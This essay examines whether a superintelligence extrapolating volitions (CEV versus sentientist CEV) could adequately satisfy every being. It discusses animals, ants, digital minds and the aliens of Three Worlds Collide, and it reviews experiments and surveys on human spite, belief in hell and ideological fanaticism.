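An ASI that ignores a fanatic's wish to punish heretics can still care whether he is healthy and has friends. But if it leaves hens out of the group whose wishes it considers, what they want matters to it only as far as some included human cares about hens. CEV leaves hens out and SCEV includes them, so an outcome that is good enough for everyone under one proposal may not be under the other.

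### Moret's case for every sentient being

Moret compares a CEV limited to humans with two narrower versions, one that extrapolates only men's volitions and one that extrapolates only the volition of the chief executive whose company builds the ASI. Either could turn out well. The chief executive, for example, might on reflection care about everyone else as much as about himself. But the people left out would be unwise to rely on that, and Moret thinks animals are in the same position when an ASI extrapolates only human volitions.

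He thinks animals and digital minds are in a worse position. People care most about those who resemble them, and already make farmed animals suffer immensely for the sake of taste. An ASI that served only humans might also spread wildlife to other planets for people who love nature, or simulate history in enough detail that the simulated people and animals suffer. Biological humans in such conditions would resist or stop having children, whereas wild animals keep breeding and software is easy to copy.

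One participant in the online discussion of the paper asked what further reason there is to include animals. If humans would care about animals on reflection, the participant argued, CEV already protects them, and if they wouldn't, it is unclear why anyone should override what humans want. Moret replied that he was writing for people who already accept that animal suffering is bad, and that he takes no position on what makes moral claims true. The objection is strong against someone who defines morality as what humanity would want on reflection. But someone who cares about hens today can prefer SCEV without any theory of morality, because it protects hens even if other people's reflection goes badly.

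### Yudkowsky's case for living humans

In the Arbital entry on CEV, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. People could be wrong that mammals matter, and if they are right, their extrapolated volitions will protect mammals anyway. Extrapolated animals might have dreadful wishes, such as becoming god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Finally, some people don't care about animals, and programmers who want to be fair should not favour those who do.

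According to the entry, the first two reasons would equally justify the builders of an ASI in extrapolating only their own volition. The argument therefore depends mostly on fairness among the people who could fight over the project. "Everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Animals don't fund the project, permit it or get angry about it, so they aren't parties to the agreement.

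Yudkowsky includes babies and uncontacted tribes, even though they, like animals, aren't parties to the agreement about whose volition to extrapolate. He thinks that ignoring them would be jerkish and might offend their relatives, and that including all humans keeps the boundary simple. Moret answers that ignoring powerless animals is jerkish too, and that people making this choice long ago would have felt comfortable excluding many powerless humans. He also points out that if excluding animals matters, membership must affect what the ASI does, so excluded animals can't expect equal treatment.

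A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts that living humans are the obvious group whose volition should be extrapolated. A rich woman might want influence to depend on present wealth, a traditionalist might include the dead, and a mother of many children might include future generations. Weighting everyone equally would also reduce the influence of nearly all the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

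Yudkowsky's main question is which group people could agree on, and Moret's is which beings deserve consideration. Extrapolating only humans' volition could be the easiest option to agree on and still treat hens unjustly.

### Why a smaller group is easier to satisfy

Any outcome that is adequate for everyone in a group is also adequate for everyone in any part of that group, so leaving beings out can never make the group harder to satisfy. For example, an ASI that serves only the chief executive succeeds unless he wants something impossible.

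*Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of a person who wants a simple country life with real, unmodified animals until the end of the universe. If his farm has hens and a fox, whether the ASI can satisfy everyone depends on whose wishes count. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which counts only humans, it can give him the farm as long as no other human objects. Under sentientist CEV (SCEV), which counts all sentient beings, the hens' wish not to be eaten conflicts with his, although the same things happen to them on the farm in both cases.

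Some humans would mind, and Yudkowsky expects that a small group of determined vegans could protect animals within CEV. But *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* describes designers who remove everyone's veto because of Cederborg's fanatics, and accept that a few people will use their share of resources in ways others find repellent. The vegans would then lose their means of protecting Walter's hens. The post suggests that most people would trade away the suffering for something they value more, and that happy animals would probably far outnumber suffering ones. That world would be much better than the present one, but still bad for hens whose owners refused to trade.

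### What a tiger wants

A tiger kills a deer or another animal of similar size about once a week. Whether a superintelligence could satisfy both the tiger and the deer depends on what the tiger would want after extrapolation.

If a tiger wants to eat, the ASI can grow venison without a deer. If the tiger also wants to stalk, chase and pounce, a robot deer that runs well and tastes right could be enough. The tiger's wish conflicts with the deer's only if it wants to kill a living deer. Street's Caligula wants his victims to suffer, but a tiger probably doesn't know that deer suffer, let alone want them to. So the robot wouldn't deceive the tiger about anything it cares about, whereas the faked pictures deceived Ada about something she cared about.

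Martina Cecchetti and colleagues at the University of Exeter (2021) tried several ways to stop 355 pet cats from hunting. Cats that switched to grain-free food with plenty of meat protein brought home 36% less prey, and cats whose owners played with them for five to ten minutes a day brought home 25% less. Food and play each seem to replace only part of what cats get from hunting, but a superintelligence could presumably provide better substitutes.

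It would be easier for an ASI to feed a tiger than to extrapolate its volition. Yudkowsky defines extrapolated volition partly as what someone would want if they were closer to the person they would like to be, and a tiger presumably has no opinion about what kind of tiger it would like to be. The ASI would have to add the ability to reflect to its model of the tiger, and there are many ways to do so. With something like human sympathy, the modeled tiger might give up deer altogether, while with only an ability to plan, it might become a better hunter. By choosing between these versions, the ASI would come close to inventing the volition it is supposed to discover. The problem is worse for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

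The extrapolated tiger might ask the ASI to make the real tiger more intelligent. Moret reports conditions under which an animal could survive such a change as the same individual. The change must be gradual, and the animal must keep its memories, many of its desires, and the ability to use its old skills from time to time. A tiger's skills include killing, so even a more intelligent tiger might need the robot deer.

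### Prey and parasites

If the ASI saved the deer from the tiger, it would also have to feed the deer, treat their diseases and limit their births, because deer without predators breed until they starve.

Species that have many young are much harder to satisfy. Suppose a pair of frogs produces 2,000 tadpoles, and the ASI keeps all of them alive to breed. Each pair becomes 1,000 pairs, and after five generations there are 10¹⁵ pairs. Contraception would solve this if frogs want only to mate. But if a frog's extrapolated volition is to have 2,000 surviving children, and each generation of its descendants wants the same, any amount of matter will soon run out.

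The critic in the same discussion who raised the problem of the ants thought parasites were even harder to deal with than predators. His example was the guinea worm, which grows inside people and causes agonising pain as it comes out through the skin. He was glad that Jimmy Carter had worked to eradicate it, even if the worms are sentient.

He may be right ecologically, but a worm's wishes look easier to satisfy than a tiger's. The worm needs warm tissue and a way to reproduce. It doesn't seem to care whether the tissue belongs to anybody, so an ASI could grow some without a brain attached. The people hardest to satisfy might be those who love nature as it is now and would be horrified by a planet of robot deer and brainless tissue grown for worms.

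### Whether victims outweigh their predators

Moret considers the objection that predators' wishes could give the ASI violent goals. He replies that the victims' wishes would count extremely heavily against this, because there would be an enormous number of victims and the wish to escape terrible suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have.

Suppose a tiger would eat 50 deer in a year. The tiger scores 1 with live prey and 0.6 with robot prey, and each deer scores 0.9 if it lives and 0 if eaten. Switching to robots lowers the tiger's score by 0.4 and raises the deer's combined score by 45, so an ASI that adds up scores will switch. This is a good answer to the fear that tigers will take over the ASI's goals, but it shows only that the deer's gain outweighs the tiger's loss. Everyone has enough only if 0.6 is enough for the tiger, which doesn't depend on the number of deer.

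Counting wishes also favours the wrong side when many small animals feed on one large one. A sheep can carry thousands of blood-sucking stomach worms. If each worm's wish to feed counted for even a thousandth of the sheep's wish to be well, the worms could outweigh the sheep. Moret would then have to rely on the strength of the sheep's wish, or on doubts about whether worms feel anything.

### Twenty quadrillion ants

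Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants (20 × 10¹⁵) are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for each of the 8 billion humans. The critic argued that if each ant counted as much as each human, human wishes would count for almost nothing. He also estimated that an ant needs about a ten-millionth of the resources a human does. An ASI that gave a human less weight than ten million ants would therefore have a reason to replace people with ants.

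Moret answered with a passage he had to cut from the published paper. In it, the superintelligence would multiply the strength of a being's interests by the probability that the being is sentient. Equal consideration in this sense means giving equal weight to equally strong interests, so an ant need not count as much as a person.

Ants outweigh humanity unless multiplying an ant's chance of being sentient by the strength of its interests gives a very small number. Suppose ants have a 10% chance of being sentient, and an ant's interests, if it has any, are a thousandth as strong as a human's. Each ant then has a ten-thousandth of a human's weight, and ants together still outweigh humanity by 250 to 1. The two would balance if each ant had 0.0000004 of a human's weight. The critic added that science might one day remove the doubt about sentience, after which only the strength of the interests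 could keep an ant's weight down.

He had spent months trying to repair a similar system himself. He considered giving each species a comparable share of weight and dividing it among its members. But there are more than 14,000 known ant species, so with equal shares a human would count for only about 180 ants, far fewer than the ten million he thought necessary. He preferred weighting by body mass or need for resources. Schultheiss and colleagues put the total mass of ants at about a fifth of humanity's, so under weighting by mass, people together would count for about five times as much as ants. However, farm mammals such as cattle and pigs have more total mass than people, so they would count for more than humanity.

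These difficulties come from adding up wishes. If the aim is for everyone to have enough, the number of ants matters only because each one uses resources. By the critic's own figure, 20 quadrillion ants need about as many resources as 2 billion people, which an ASI could surely provide.

Extrapolation might make ants' wishes take more resources to satisfy, since Moret suggested that their extrapolated wishes could include raising the real ants to superhuman intelligence. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. If every ant used as much as the average person does today, the total would be 5 × 10¹⁹ watts, still less than a millionth of the sun's output. The ants would be impossible to satisfy if they wanted vastly more than a modern human has, or wanted the planet to themselves.

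Moret said the exchange had made him less confident that implementing SCEV would be best all things considered, though he still thought there were strong reasons in its favour.

### Digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider software minds that, unlike ants, could copy themselves as fast as hardware became available. If one such mind and each of its copies made one new copy every day, they would outnumber humanity after 33 days. If the ASI had enough resources for 10²⁴ of them, those resources would run out after 80 days. The ASI therefore could not grant a right to make unlimited copies and also give every copy enough, however large its resources.

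Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They might need fewer resources to run, experience many years of life in one calendar year, or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. An ASI that wanted the largest total of wellbeing would give them all the resources, leaving none for humans.

If the ASI instead gives everyone enough, the same efficiency makes digital minds easy to satisfy. A mind that can live a magnificent life on the electricity for a light bulb needs very little, unless its wish is insatiable or its idea of enough rises with its capacity for pleasure.

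Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because a ten-thousandth of such enormous wealth would still make them very rich. Like separate worlds, this compromise would not satisfy people who care what the rest of the universe contains.

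### Beings who do not exist yet

Moret's proposal counts only the beings that exist at the time of each decision, so the ASI can't raise its own score by creating easily pleased minds. But the existing beings could still ask for many new minds. Moret thinks they wouldn't want this once their volitions were extrapolated, because they would understand that every new mind would have a share in controlling the ASI. That is probably true of most of them, but a fanatic might want a billion copies of himself for exactly that reason, and the others' volitions would have to outweigh his.

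The rule also lets the ASI change course. Moret accepts that an ASI might start spreading wildlife to other planets because humans wanted it to. Once the animals existed and suffered, their volitions would count too, and he thinks the ASI would almost certainly stop the suffering. Ben might get a living planet, but the ASI might later remove whatever made it wild.

A more serious difficulty is that living people could create a group too large for any ASI to satisfy. Suppose there are enough resources for 100 people, and the 60 people alive form 30 couples who each want four children. If the ASI grants their wish, there will be 180 people to support. Extrapolated parents would foresee this, and most would presumably settle for fewer children, but Moret's rule does not require them to. The designers could forbid the ASI to create anyone it couldn't adequately support for life, but some parents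 would then have to go without children they deeply wanted.

### Three species and no outcome that suits them all

Unlike ants or software, aliens might have their own civilisation, as the mildly xenophobic aliens in the original thought experiment do. One of Moret's critics would leave aliens out until humanity met them, and then make whatever deals seemed sensible. He thought humans are probably similar enough to avoid extreme conflicts with one another, but that aliens could want anything.

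Yudkowsky had imagined such a meeting in a novella, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote partly to illustrate ideas about the nature of morality. A human starship meets two alien species at the remains of an exploded star. *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the opening chapter, introduces the Babyeaters, whose ancestors had far more children than they could feed. These ancestors kept the young in communal pens, ate most of them, and punished any parent who hid a child. Eating children became the centre of the species' morality, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". The children are old enough to talk when they are eaten, and they beg for their lives.

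Technology would now let the Babyeaters have only as many children as they can raise, but they have chosen to keep the custom of eating their young. They value it for its own sake, so no substitute will do, just as none would for a tiger that wanted the kill itself. The elders in their stories explain that no species can learn to cooperate without eating its young. Extrapolation would correct this belief, since humans are a counterexample, but the Babyeaters would probably still think it noble to sacrifice a child one loves.

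The second species, the Superhappies, are far more advanced and want to end all pain. In *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth chapter, they propose that all three species change their values until each finds the others acceptable. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young became conscious, and in return humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat them at the same stage. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, and the Superhappies would gain a sense of humour and a taste for more complicated pleasures.

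The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies prepare to change them by force. The humans discover they can blow up the star where the three species met, which would cut off the only route between them. A reader suggested going home first and blowing up the star of Huygens, a human colony, so that the Superhappies could still reach the Babyeaters but not the rest of humanity.

| Outcome | Babyeater adults | Babyeater children | Humans | Superhappies |
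|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Superhappies impose their plan | Lose their custom | Are safe once conscious | Lose much of their nature | Get most of what they want |
| Humans blow up the meeting place | Keep their custom | Go on dying in agony | Stay as they are, except for the dead crew | Can help nobody |
| Humans blow up the star of Huygens | Lose their custom | Are safe once conscious | Stay as they are, but lose a colony | Cannot end human pain |

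Each outcome leaves at least one party with much less than it would consider enough. According to TV Tropes, a fan wiki, one of the story's two endings uses the readers' solution, and Yudkowsky considers the ending in which billions of humans die the good one.

The Superhappies bargain generously, and the human captain thinks their procedure may be the best one for when species meet, but it works by changing what the parties want. A Babyeater who is content to eat mindless infants after the Superhappies have altered him is satisfied in the same sense that Ada would be after taking a drug. The captain is inclined to accept the bargain for himself, so his case is different if he would still accept it on reflection.

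One reader wondered what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting new species. If each merger mixed old and new values equally, less than a thousandth of their original values would remain after ten meetings. Merging with every species they met could therefore be ruinous in a crowded universe, even if a single merger were tolerable.

An ASI might find a better solution than any in the table. Another reader suggested that humans could have their pain switched off by default, with each person free to switch it on. That would address the Superhappies' concern for human children, who never agreed to suffer, and might let adults keep enough of their old nature. It would not resolve the conflict between the Babyeaters and their children. Yudkowsky designed the Babyeaters to want something their children could not accept, so they show only that such a conflict is conceivable.

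The children are not a party to the negotiations, but SCEV would include them. A child in the pen wants to live. Under Yudkowsky's formula, however, the child's extrapolated volition is what it would want if it knew more and had grown up farther together with the others. Every adult Babyeater was once a child who escaped being eaten, and nearly all of them came to approve of the custom. An ASI that models the child growing up among its own kind may conclude that the child would want its parents to eat it.

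## How likely irreconcilable wishes are among humans

The Babyeaters are invented, but researchers can study what real humans want now, and ask which of those wishes would survive reflection.

### How rare such wishes would have to be

Suppose each of 8 billion people independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of still holding, after full reflection, a wish that no ASI could satisfy alongside somebody else's. On average, eight people would hold one. The chance that nobody does is

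(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.03%.

If each person has a one in ten billion chance of holding such a wish, the expected number of people who hold one falls to 0.8, and the chance that nobody does rises to about 45%. For that chance to reach 95%, the rate would have to be about one in 156 billion people, which is more people than have ever lived.

No survey could establish a rate that low. Even if researchers could test 10,000 randomly chosen people and found none with irreconcilable wishes, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 people in 10,000 have them, which could still be as many as 2.4 million people worldwide.

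The calculation assumes that each person keeps or loses the wish independently of everyone else. If some discovery or argument removes such wishes from everyone who reflects for long enough, the rate is zero, however many people there are. Someone who is 70% sure that reflection works this way should be at least 70% sure that no irreconcilable wishes would remain. But the discovery or argument would have to persuade everyone. If a billion people start with such wishes and it fails to persuade one in ten million of them, a hundred people still have theirs.

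People's wishes are also not independent when they come from the same church or party. Suppose a million people share a doctrine that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving reflection, and that if it survives, they will all have an irreconcilable wish. Nobody else has one. The expected number of people with an irreconcilable wish is 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody has one. If each of the million instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected number would be the same, but the chance that nobody has one would be practically zero. Shared origins therefore make it more likely that reflection removes every conflict, but any conflict that survives will involve many people.

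The likelihood of a conflict also depends on how many people must hold particular wishes for it to arise. One person who wants everyone else to suffer is enough, because everyone else wants not to. Ada's wish for a lifeless planet, however, causes a conflict only if someone like Ben wants life on that planet.

### The case that human values overlap

One of Moret's critics thought humans are similar enough to avoid extreme conflicts, and biology gives this some support. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that complex mental machinery must be much the same in everybody. Building it takes many genes working together, and sexual reproduction mixes two parents' genes in every generation, so if the design differed greatly from person to person, children would not inherit a working version. If they are right, people differ mostly in degree, as they do in height or in how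 quickly they lose their temper.

But the same machinery can produce very different wishes, just as the ability to learn a language, which everyone is born with, has produced thousands of languages. Humans also share anger and the desire for revenge.

History is more encouraging. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, is mainly a warning, but it describes a world much less fanatical than in the early 1940s. Over about 250 years, classical liberalism spread from a handful of philosophers to most governments, which at least claim to aspire to it. People who can choose where to live mostly move to open societies. Membership of the white supremacist Ku Klux Klan fell from 3–5 million in the 1920s to 3,000–6,000 today.

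The Klan's membership fell roughly a thousandfold through ordinary social change, without help from a superintelligence. Thousands of members still remained, which shows why reaching nearly everyone is much easier than reaching everyone.

Optimists can add that much of the harm people do is a by-product of getting something else. In a discussion under his earlier post *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus says that most people seem to care somewhat about animal welfare, though not enough to give up meat, and that technology could make kindness much easier. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that technology can also make cruelty more tempting, as it did when factory farming made meat cheap. Both could be right about the next fifty years, but Althaus's point matters more for an ASI trying to satisfy everyone, because a person who only wants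 the meat does not need the animal to suffer.

### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

Some people seem to want others to lose out. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Each person earned money by betting, but two members of every group could bet more in each round and later received an extra gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then anonymously give up some of their own money to destroy other people's. Destroying a pound cost between 2p and 25p, and nobody could profit from it.

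In the main sessions, 62.5% of participants paid to destroy someone else's money, and the average person lost 48.7% of their earnings this way. Confusion doesn't explain the result, because 58% of those who seemed to understand the task and had also heard the rules explained aloud still destroyed money.

In Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning experiment, most players destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of the next richest player's. Players who received no gifts considered whether others deserved their money, so many of them were probably objecting to an unfair procedure. Zizzo and Oswald think the players who did receive gifts expected others to burn their money and were retaliating in advance. An ASI could satisfy people with either motive by dividing resources fairly and protecting everyone from attack.

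In Zizzo's follow-up experiment, *Fear the Evil Eye*, the computer carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so no two people could burn each other's money. Almost half of the participants still burnt some, destroying about 23% of what the others had earned. Fear of mutual destruction therefore explained only part of the burning.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove the other motives too. Forty Dutch students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost to themselves. The partners had equal expected earnings, and students who happened to earn less did not destroy noticeably more.

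Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see exactly what they had done. In the other version, chance also destroyed some of each student's money, so students usually couldn't tell whether their partner was responsible. The rate there was 39.4%. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to a pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledge that some students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same.

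Later research leaves little doubt that people behave this way in the laboratory. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies covering 24,086 participants in 38 countries. Participants destroyed other people's money in about 30% of cases, and on average they destroyed 20% of the maximum possible. The paper found no sign that studies showing more destruction were more likely to be published. It is much less clear whether people want the destruction for its own sake.

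### Fear, scarcity and other people

*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments that separate nastiness from other motives. In one, by Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan, either of two players could pay to "deactivate" the other, who then lost all their earnings and could no longer strike back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one player had it. In a simpler version by Dora Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants struck first when both players could attack, but only 4% did when the other player could not attack. When participants could defend themselves instead, most of those who would have struck did that.

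Extrapolation would probably remove most wishes of this kind. A person who knew that the other player meant no harm would have no reason to attack. Even a person with a dangerous opponent would have no reason to attack in a world run by an ASI that protected everyone.

Scarcity matters too. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues ran a similar experiment with livestock herders in southern Namibia, in areas with similar cultures but different amounts of grazing. In the poorer areas, 40% destroyed a partner's money, compared with 23.3% in the richer ones. Fear of losing money was again part of the reason, but among herders who did not expect to lose any, 22% in the poorer areas and 7% in the richer ones still destroyed some. Plenty might therefore reduce spite as well as competition, though people who had grown up in poverty might take time to change.

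Some of the other influences are very slight. None of the participants who hugged before playing destroyed anything, compared with 22% of those who did not hug. Giving people something else to do also reduced destruction, which suggests that some of them were bored. Wishes to destroy that disappear this easily are unlikely to survive long reflection.

The company people keep can make them kinder or crueller. Adolescents in eastern Slovakia who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to follow the example if the victim belonged to the Roma minority. When their peers were peaceful, the discrimination almost disappeared. As with the discussion groups in Colorado, whether a boy's hatred survived in an ASI's model of him could depend on the company the ASI chose for that model.

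### What is left when the excuses are gone

In some experiments, a minority still destroys other people's money without any apparent excuse. When Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had people play just once, with random losses that could conceal their choices, 25.8% destroyed money, and 56.3% of these expected their partners to do the same. The rest, about 11% of all participants, destroyed money without expecting to lose any. Subhasish Chowdhury and colleagues found almost the same share, 11.5%, among Americans who could reduce a stranger's income for free and had no retaliation to fear.

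In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) tested a much larger and more representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. Each could pay €0.20 to destroy €1 of a partner's €2. Among people deciding alone, 13% would pay even if the partner chose to do no harm. The share rose to 21% among people in anonymous groups of three, where nobody could tell whose choice had counted.

In an earlier experiment with students, the same change raised the share from 4% to 13%. When groups had to talk and decide together, only 2% destroyed anything. Of the few groups in which most members initially favoured destruction, 89% decided against it. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people feel freer to be nasty when they feel less responsible.

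If the people who hid their choices were ashamed of them, extrapolation is more likely to reconcile their wishes with other people's. A man who is ashamed of his spite presumably wishes to be less spiteful, and his extrapolated volition would reflect that. But people also hide things because they fear what others will think, and reflection might remove the fear but not the spite.

The standard game may also exaggerate how common nastiness is, because participants who can only do harm or do nothing may do harm out of curiosity. When Bauer and colleagues added the option of being kind and made the partner passive, destruction was generally lower in a comparable sample of adults. They recommend caution about the high rates in the standard game.

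If 11% of humanity has some taste for harming strangers, that is 880 million people. Even if reflection cured all but one in a million of them, 880 would remain. But the experiments tested whether people would destroy a stranger's euro, not whether they would have less than enough if someone stopped them, and hardly anyone would think their life inadequate for that reason. In the game where one player could take everything from a harmless partner, nobody did. A taste for slight harm may be fairly common and a taste for serious harm rare, though these were small experiments with money, and there have been torturers in history.

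### Wanting more than other people

People can want to outrank others without being cruel. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. About half chose the first world, giving up half their potential income to be ahead. Respondents cared more about relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about relative position in holiday time.

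Some respondents who preferred to be ahead may have had practical reasons. Houses with a sea view are limited, and the people with the most money get them. A higher income than one's neighbours' may also bring security, respect or a better choice of partner. An ASI could provide most of these without putting anybody at the top. The survey was also hypothetical, and people who prefer to be ahead might still be content with $100,000.

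But a wish for rank need not depend on fear or false belief. A runner who wants to be the fastest person alive knows that everyone else must be slower. Abundance might even make such wishes more important. Althaus suggests in an online comment that status contests with one winner for every loser could become more common as scarcity declines, and that people might then disagree more about what is valuable in itself because they would no longer need to argue about jobs or prices.

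Conflicts over rank can affect enormous numbers of people, but the loss is usually small, since most people already live with not being the best at anything. The wish to be the best makes someone impossible to satisfy adequately only if they would find any lower place unbearable even after reflection.

### Belief in hell and the wish to build one

A little over half of American adults believe in hell, according to a large Pew Research Center survey from 2023 and 2024. That figure is very weak evidence of how many would want an ASI to create one. A woman may believe in hell because the Bible teaches it, be terrified that her son will go there, and be overjoyed to learn that it doesn't exist.

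Some religious thinkers have gone further and described hell as something the saved will enjoy. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked, though he explained that their joy would be in God's justice and their own escape, not in the suffering itself. If believers learned through extrapolation that there was no such God, or that his justice did not require hell, they would lose that reason to rejoice.

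Althaus and his co-authors asked 1,084 people in six countries more directly whether they wanted others to suffer forever. They counted only those who said that if there were no hell, people ought to make one where the wicked would suffer terribly for eternity, that unbearable pain for evil people should last forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that these people made up 11% to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

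The question asks people to imagine that hell doesn't exist, so they can't simply be reporting what their religion teaches. China's place in the higher group also suggests that scripture doesn't fully explain the answers, since few Chinese people belong to a religion that teaches eternal damnation. Requiring three consistent answers excludes many people who clicked carelessly.

There are still several reasons to doubt that an eighth of Americans would want this after reflection:

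- With about 180 people per country on average, chance alone could change each figure by five percentage points or so.
- "Evil people" probably brings to mind Hitler or a child murderer. Agreeing may be a way of expressing horror at what they did, and respondents had no victim in front of them.
- Nobody can properly imagine forever. Someone who would want a torturer to suffer for ten years may choose "forever" because it sounds suitably severe, and change his mind once he understood that the first trillion years would be only the beginning.
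- Some may want hell as a deterrent, which would be unnecessary if an ASI could prevent the crimes.

But deterrence is probably not the only motive. In experiments that Molly Crockett and colleagues published in 2014, people paid to punish someone who had treated them or others unfairly, even when that person would never learn of the punishment and so could not learn from it. The punishments were small sums of money, but the result suggests that many people want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake. That makes the wish harder to dismiss as a mistake. Whether it would survive extrapolation depends on what people would think after learning how the wrongdoer came to be cruel, and on whether they would want to be less vengeful.

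### Fanatics

Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. They estimate, very roughly, that 500 million to 1 billion people are fanatics, or 6% to 12% of humanity. To get this number, they add up religious fundamentalists, extreme nationalists and revolutionary communists, mostly using surveys about violence, and allow for overlap. For example, they use a 2013 Pew survey of 39 countries which suggests that around 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam. The evidence is thin, and their estimate for extreme nationalists alone ranges from 50 to 400 million.

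The estimated number of people with irreconcilable wishes depends heavily on where one sets the threshold. Some respondents may readily endorse violence because they will never have to commit it, while others may hide how much they approve of it. Many who give alarming answers may be repeating what their community expects.

Althaus and his co-authors argue that ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust and Stalin's and Mao's mass killings. But not everyone who took part was a fanatic. Some followers conformed, others wanted a career, and many were looking for meaning in a chaotic world, which an ASI could offer them without any enemies. The deaths are much better evidence of what fanatical leaders can do with an obedient population than of how many people wanted the deaths for their own sake.

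False beliefs also cause much of the conflict between people's wishes. The Nazis believed in a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist. A man who wants to execute people for leaving his religion usually thinks that God commands it, or that apostates will lead others to damnation. If he is mistaken and extrapolation corrects the mistake, he may lose the wish.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* nevertheless warns that fanatics may endorse their values even after idealisation. They treat doubt as evil and would resist a "long reflection", a period of careful deliberation before humanity makes irreversible decisions. This resistance would hinder a real public debate more than it would hinder CEV, which does not need their cooperation because an ASI can give its model of a fanatic all the books he refuses to read.

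But the refusal can also be part of what a fanatic wants. The person he would most like to be might be someone whose faith never wavers. Adding knowledge to the model of him would then weaken his faith, while making the model more like his ideal would strengthen it. If the result depended on which change came first, his volition would have a wide spread, and the ASI couldn't simply conclude that extrapolation had cured his fanaticism.

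Another possibility, which Althaus raised in an online comment, is that some religious or political fanatics might decide that giving up their beliefs would be the greatest evil, and use AI to make reality match those beliefs instead. For example, a man who discovered that God had not made a hell might conclude that someone should make one. His wish would then have outlived the false belief it was based on. People do sometimes keep wanting things after the original reason has gone, but it is hard to say how often they would do so after careful thought.

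### People who enjoy cruelty

Fanatics often think they are doing good, while people with malevolent traits may not care whether they are. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus lists psychopathy, sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and spitefulness among these traits. In 2020, he and Tobias Baumann wrote a longer report on the damage people with such traits could do in positions of power.

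A 2021 review by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 1.2% of adults are psychopaths by the strictest common test, or around 70 million people worldwide. Most of them are probably no obstacle to satisfying everyone's wishes. Psychopathy mainly involves a lack of remorse and concern for others, and someone who merely doesn't care whether others suffer can have everything he wants without their suffering. Althaus argues similarly that selfish people could accept resources in return for avoiding cruelty.

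Sadists are harder to compensate, because the suffering is what they want. In an experiment that Erin Buckels and colleagues published in 2013, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, and those who scored high on sadism were willing to do a boring task for the chance. Because they had to work for it, their behavior fits a wish to hurt for its own sake better than behavior in the money-burning games does. But a blast of noise is much milder than what Street's Caligula wants, and simulated victims might be enough for many sadists.

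According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, some people with malevolent urges would remove them if they could, while others endorse them and regard empathy as a weakness. In a footnote, Althaus asks how many belong to the first group but doesn't answer. Whether a superintelligence could satisfy everyone depends mostly on the size of the second group. Even if only one in a million of the 70 million psychopaths would insist on real victims after reflection, that would be 70 people.

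### How many people would lose, and how much

A single irreconcilable wish would mean that an ASI could not satisfy everyone, but it would not mean that the conflict was large. If eight fanatics needed heretics to suffer and the ASI refused, those eight would have less than enough, but the rest of the world's eight billion people might still have plenty, which no government has come close to achieving.

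The size of a conflict depends on how many people fall below their adequate level, how far below it they fall, and who gives way. The table compares rough judgments of what each side might lose over the wishes in the experiments and surveys. Its first column of numbers describes people as they are now.

| Wish | Share who express it now | Loss to the wisher if refused | Loss to others if granted |
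|---|---|---|---|
| To destroy a harmless stranger's small sum of money | 0% to 15.5% in one-sided games | Almost none | Small |
| To earn more than other people | About half in one survey | Small for most | Small for most |
| To punish evil people forever | 11% to 25% in six countries | Unknown, probably small for most | Total, for those punished |
| To impose an ideology by violence | Perhaps 6% to 12% | Severe for true believers | Severe or total |

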